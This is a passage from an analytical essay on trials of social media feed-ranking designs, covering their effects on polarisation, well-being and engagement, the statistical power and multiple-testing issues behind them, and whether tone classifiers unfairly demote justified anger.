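Two other differences between the trials could matter. The Challenge's questions covered how often people felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in their daily lives, and may miss a rise in anxiety. Its participants spent only about nine minutes a day on the altered feeds. Those in the hiding trial reported nearly two hours a day on social media, most of it on a computer, although people often misjudge their own use. Researchers could separate these explanations by randomly assigning people to hiding or demotion, using the same classifier and questionnaire for both.

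The Challenge did find a small decline in user experience, measured by an index of whether people had recently made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, been affected negatively or seen content they considered bad for the world. The average fall of 0.038 SD came mainly from Add News (0.068) and Challenging Stereotypes (0.064). Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be upsetting, that people dislike having their preconceptions contradicted, and that the new posts may have displaced ones they valued. Displacement is a weaker explanation for Add News, which did not delete any posts.

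Add News also had the largest estimated effect on polarisation, so the most effective design may also have annoyed users the most. Demoting toxic posts had a similar effect on polarisation without a significant fall in user experience (0.016 SD).

### Time, adverts and engagement

Platforms earn most of their money from advertising, so they have reason to resist a remedy that makes people leave sooner. The table shows how each of the Challenge's designs changed the daily minutes people spent on each platform. On average, participants spent about 5.5 minutes a day on Facebook, 3.0 on X and 1.8 on Reddit.

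| Design | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.37 | +0.48 | −0.22 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.46 | +0.36 | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | +0.06 | −0.51 | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.38 | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| Simple average | −0.29 | +0.13 | −0.12 |

The paper's headline figures for the change in time spent are −0.37 minutes on Facebook, +0.32 on X and −0.20 on Reddit. The paper describes these as averages over all five designs, but they almost exactly match its figures for the two bridging designs alone, so the calculation seems to have left out the other three. A simple average of all five suggests a smaller gain on X, where Diverse Approval reduced time spent by about a sixth.

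Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform's existing ranking is not always the best for business, so a feed can sometimes improve without losing users' attention. The results for X support this for four of the five designs, but the same four reduced use on Facebook.

An earlier trial by some of the researchers who studied mental health found a clearer cost to the platforms. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks in a trial with 742 people. An index of engagement fell by 0.054 SD. People spent 9% less time on Facebook, and saw 27% fewer adverts there and 6% fewer on Twitter. At the advertising prices the researchers used, Facebook lost about 65 cents per treated user over the six weeks.

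Treated users also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other websites, mainly social media such as Reddit, where the extension hid nothing. A company that hid toxic content might therefore lose users to rivals that did not. Treated users' own posts and comments became 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter. This supports the idea that people write less toxic content when they see less of it, which could increase the effect of a full rollout.

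A fall in engagement does not show that users are worse off. Someone may dislike a nasty post but be unable to resist reading the replies, so more such posts would raise their engagement and lower their well-being. In a survey experiment with 4,120 people, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. Participants also appeared to want more money to read further posts if those resembled a hateful post rather than a neutral one. Profanity made no such difference. One of the researchers suggests in ProMarket that regulators should monitor what recommendation algorithms optimise and check how well it matches users' long-term welfare.

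### How large a trial must be

A trial that reports no side effects may have been too small to find them. Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if it exists. With two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is approximately

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 − *R*²) ÷ *d*²

*d* is the true effect in SD, 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and 0.84 to 80% power. *R*² is the share of the variation in people's final answers that their answers before the trial explain. Without earlier answers, *R*² is zero, and detecting an effect of 0.03 SD takes about 17,400 people per group. If earlier answers explain three-quarters of the variation, it takes about 4,400. Because the formula divides by the square of *d*, halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed.

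Using people's earlier answers makes estimates much more precise for some outcomes than for others. The Challenge had almost the same number of responses on polarisation, well-being and news knowledge, but the standard error was 0.012 SD for polarisation, 0.019 for well-being and 0.046 for news knowledge. Feelings about the parties are fairly stable, so earlier answers predict later ones well. Scores on the news quiz were harder to predict, partly because each survey used new headlines. A trial large enough to detect a benefit on one outcome can therefore be far too small to detect a harm of the same size on another.

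The next table gives the Challenge's average effects on several outcomes. The intervals follow from the published standard errors.

| Outcome | Effect (SD) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being | −0.003 | −0.040 to 0.034 |
| News knowledge | −0.024 | −0.114 to 0.066 |
| Empathy for the other party | 0.012 | −0.043 to 0.067 |
| Support for partisan violence | 0.020 | −0.015 to 0.055 |
| Belief that the other party supports violence | 0.018 | −0.035 to 0.071 |

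None of these effects is significant. The data are equally compatible with a small fall in support for partisan violence and with a rise of 0.055 SD, which would be about twice the size of the fall in polarisation (0.027 SD).

Larger trials are expensive for researchers outside the platforms. Stray and colleagues screened more than 250,000 people and spent over $400,000 to recruit 9,386 participants, about half of whom answered a later survey. At the same rates, getting 4,400 answers in each of two groups to test one new feed would cost about $700,000. They also report that their recruitment used more or less all of the American consumer research industry's capacity for a few weeks. A platform could assign the same number of people to a new feed in minutes, but it would still have to persuade them to answer surveys.

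### Many outcomes and limits set in advance

Researchers who look for side effects must measure many outcomes, and each extra test adds a chance of a false alarm. The mental-health trial used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results declared significant. Researchers sort the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compare each with 5% multiplied by its rank and divided by the number of tests. They then accept the largest *p*-value that passes and all the smaller ones. With nine secondary outcomes, the smallest *p*-value had to be below about 0.006 and the second smallest below about 0.011. The result for loneliness passed, at 0.003, but a fall in how favourably people compared themselves with others did not, at 0.037.

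Corrections like this protect against claiming too many benefits, but they also make real harms easier to miss. A sensible compromise is to apply them to claimed benefits and report every possible harm with its uncorrected interval, so readers can see how bad it might be.

Analysing subgroups adds still more tests. The Challenge's average effect on news knowledge was close to zero, but its subgroup table shows a fall of 0.147 SD among people who were not Democrats. The difference between them and Democrats is too large to dismiss as a chance result among the table's 24 comparisons, but it may still not be an effect of the feeds. The published formula assumes that, without the new feeds, both groups' scores would have changed equally from one survey to the next. If the later headlines were easier for Democrats, the resulting difference in scores could look like an effect of the feeds.

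An equivalence test can provide evidence that a side effect is small. Researchers choose a margin, the largest effect they would consider negligible in either direction. They claim equivalence only if the whole 90% interval lies within that margin on both sides of zero, which corresponds to a 5% risk of a false claim. The Challenge's 90% interval for well-being runs from −0.034 to 0.028 SD, so it would pass with a margin of 0.05 SD but fail with a margin of 0.03 SD. If the true effect were zero, a trial without participants' answers from before the treatment would need about 19,000 people per group for an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 0.03 SD.

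Side effects usually matter in only one direction, so researchers can set a limit on harm and require the 95% interval to exclude anything worse. With a limit of 0.05 SD, the Challenge's feeds would pass for well-being but fail for user experience, where the interval includes a fall of 0.062 SD. They would also fail for support for violence. This limit is only an example. Researchers should set theirs before the trial, because anyone who has seen the results can choose a limit that the feed will pass.

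Choosing the limit requires a value judgement, because 0.03 SD of depression is not obviously worth 0.03 SD of dislike. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues converted the symptoms they found into lost quality of life and estimated a cost of $158 per treated person over six weeks (interval $38 to $243), but there is no comparable estimate of the monetary value of lower polarisation.

### Effects that fade

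A reduction in dislike is worth little if it disappears within days. In *Why Depolarization is Hard*, Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood (2025) pooled results for 77 treatments from 25 published studies. The average treatment reduced animosity by 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, and the effect decayed within two weeks. They also ran two large experiments to test whether combining or repeating treatments would help. They conclude that such treatments "are not, on their own, a scalable solution" (quoted in Keskintürk, 2025, *Experiments Can’t Reduce Partisan Animosity*).

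Stray and colleagues reply that most of those treatments were one-off, whereas a platform can run a new feed indefinitely. The argument is reasonable. A reduction of 5.4 points that fades evenly over two weeks has the same total effect as a constant reduction of 5.4 points for one week. A feed that kept the gap 1.5 points smaller for six months would have about seven times that total effect. However, the Challenge's combined estimate cannot show whether the effect lasted while the feeds ran, and the team did not test what happens when people return to the ordinary feed.

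According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred*, Holliday and colleagues consider genuine dialogue the most effective tool, although it is hard to scale. They also call for changes to the incentives that reward conflict. A feed could change those incentives by giving politicians and journalists less reason to provoke outrage, but a trial on a few thousand readers cannot test this.

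### Is lower dislike the right target?

Researchers can reach opposite verdicts on the same remedy by choosing different measures. After Twitter introduced its bridging rule, Community Notes contributors gave each other more negative ratings but split less neatly into camps. In the averaging models, polarisation can fall while disagreement between connected people stays the same. Researchers also dispute whether lower affective polarisation helps democracy.

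Many people worry about partisan dislike because they expect it to make voters tolerate violence or attacks on democratic rules. Stray and colleagues describe it as a threat to democratic norms but acknowledge that other scholars have found limited evidence for the link, citing *Does affective polarization undermine democratic norms or accountability? Maybe not*, by Broockman, Kalla and Westwood (2023).

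The broadest experimental evidence comes from *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (2024), in which Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and many co-authors tested short videos, texts and exercises on 32,059 American Democrats and Republicans. Of the 25 treatments, 23 reduced partisan animosity, by up to 10.5 points out of 100. Only six reduced support for undemocratic practices, and only five reduced support for partisan violence.

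The most effective treatments also differed between outcomes. Stories about likeable people from the other party and appeals to a shared identity worked best against animosity. Correcting people's exaggerated beliefs about their opponents was better at reducing support for undemocratic practices and violence. A video about the collapse of democracy was among the best at reducing support for undemocratic practices but ranked last of the 25 treatments at reducing support for violence.

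Treatments that reduced animosity also tended to make people less willing to vote for candidates from their own party who break democratic rules. This does not prove that lower animosity caused the change, since a treatment could affect both separately, but Voelkel and colleagues consider this link a reason to keep caring about animosity.

The evidence therefore supports reducing dislike as a goal for people who value this for its own sake or for its possible effect on how people vote. It does not justify measuring dislike in place of support for violence or undemocratic practices. The Challenge did measure support for violence, but its effect on polarisation was so small that any resulting change in that support would probably have been too small to detect.

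### Hostility that may be justified

Some political conflict is legitimate, and people who have been wronged are often angry. Suppose a tenant writes that a landlord is a disgrace for letting children sleep in a mouldy room, and the landlord calmly and falsely denies it. A classifier that scores only the wording may label the tenant's post outraged and the landlord's reply reasoned. A feed that demotes outrage would then help the landlord, who did wrong.

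The Challenge's tests show that tone classifiers make mistakes. The team dropped the scores for profanity, sexual content and flirtation from the design that demoted toxic posts because those scores too often flagged constructive posts. The team also dropped the score for nuance because it mostly measured length. The design still demoted moral outrage, and even a more accurate tone classifier could not determine whether the outrage was deserved.

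Diverse Approval favoured posts predicted to appeal to both parties, so it would not have favoured a just demand that most supporters of one party rejected, however politely it was expressed.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest that hiding people who fight for a cause the reader shares can also make the reader feel more isolated. In the mental-health trial, most of the toxic political posts with an identifiable side favoured the reader's own side. This kind of isolation can explain only part of the harm, because about 9% of toxic posts on Facebook and between a quarter and a third of those on X were political.

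Stray and colleagues answer that disagreement and conflict are basic features of democracy, and that they aim to turn destructive conflict into constructive conflict, not to remove disagreement or conflict altogether. They therefore measured dislike, empathy and support for violence, and did not count increased agreement on policy as a success.

That is a good answer to the accusation that they want everyone to think alike, but it does not settle whether their feeds treat people with grievances fairly, because none of the survey outcomes measures whose posts lost readers. The team recorded 196 million posts and comments that participants saw, and could use them to check which topics and groups each design moved down or replaced. Independent judges could then read a sample of the demoted posts and decide how many made a serious complaint.
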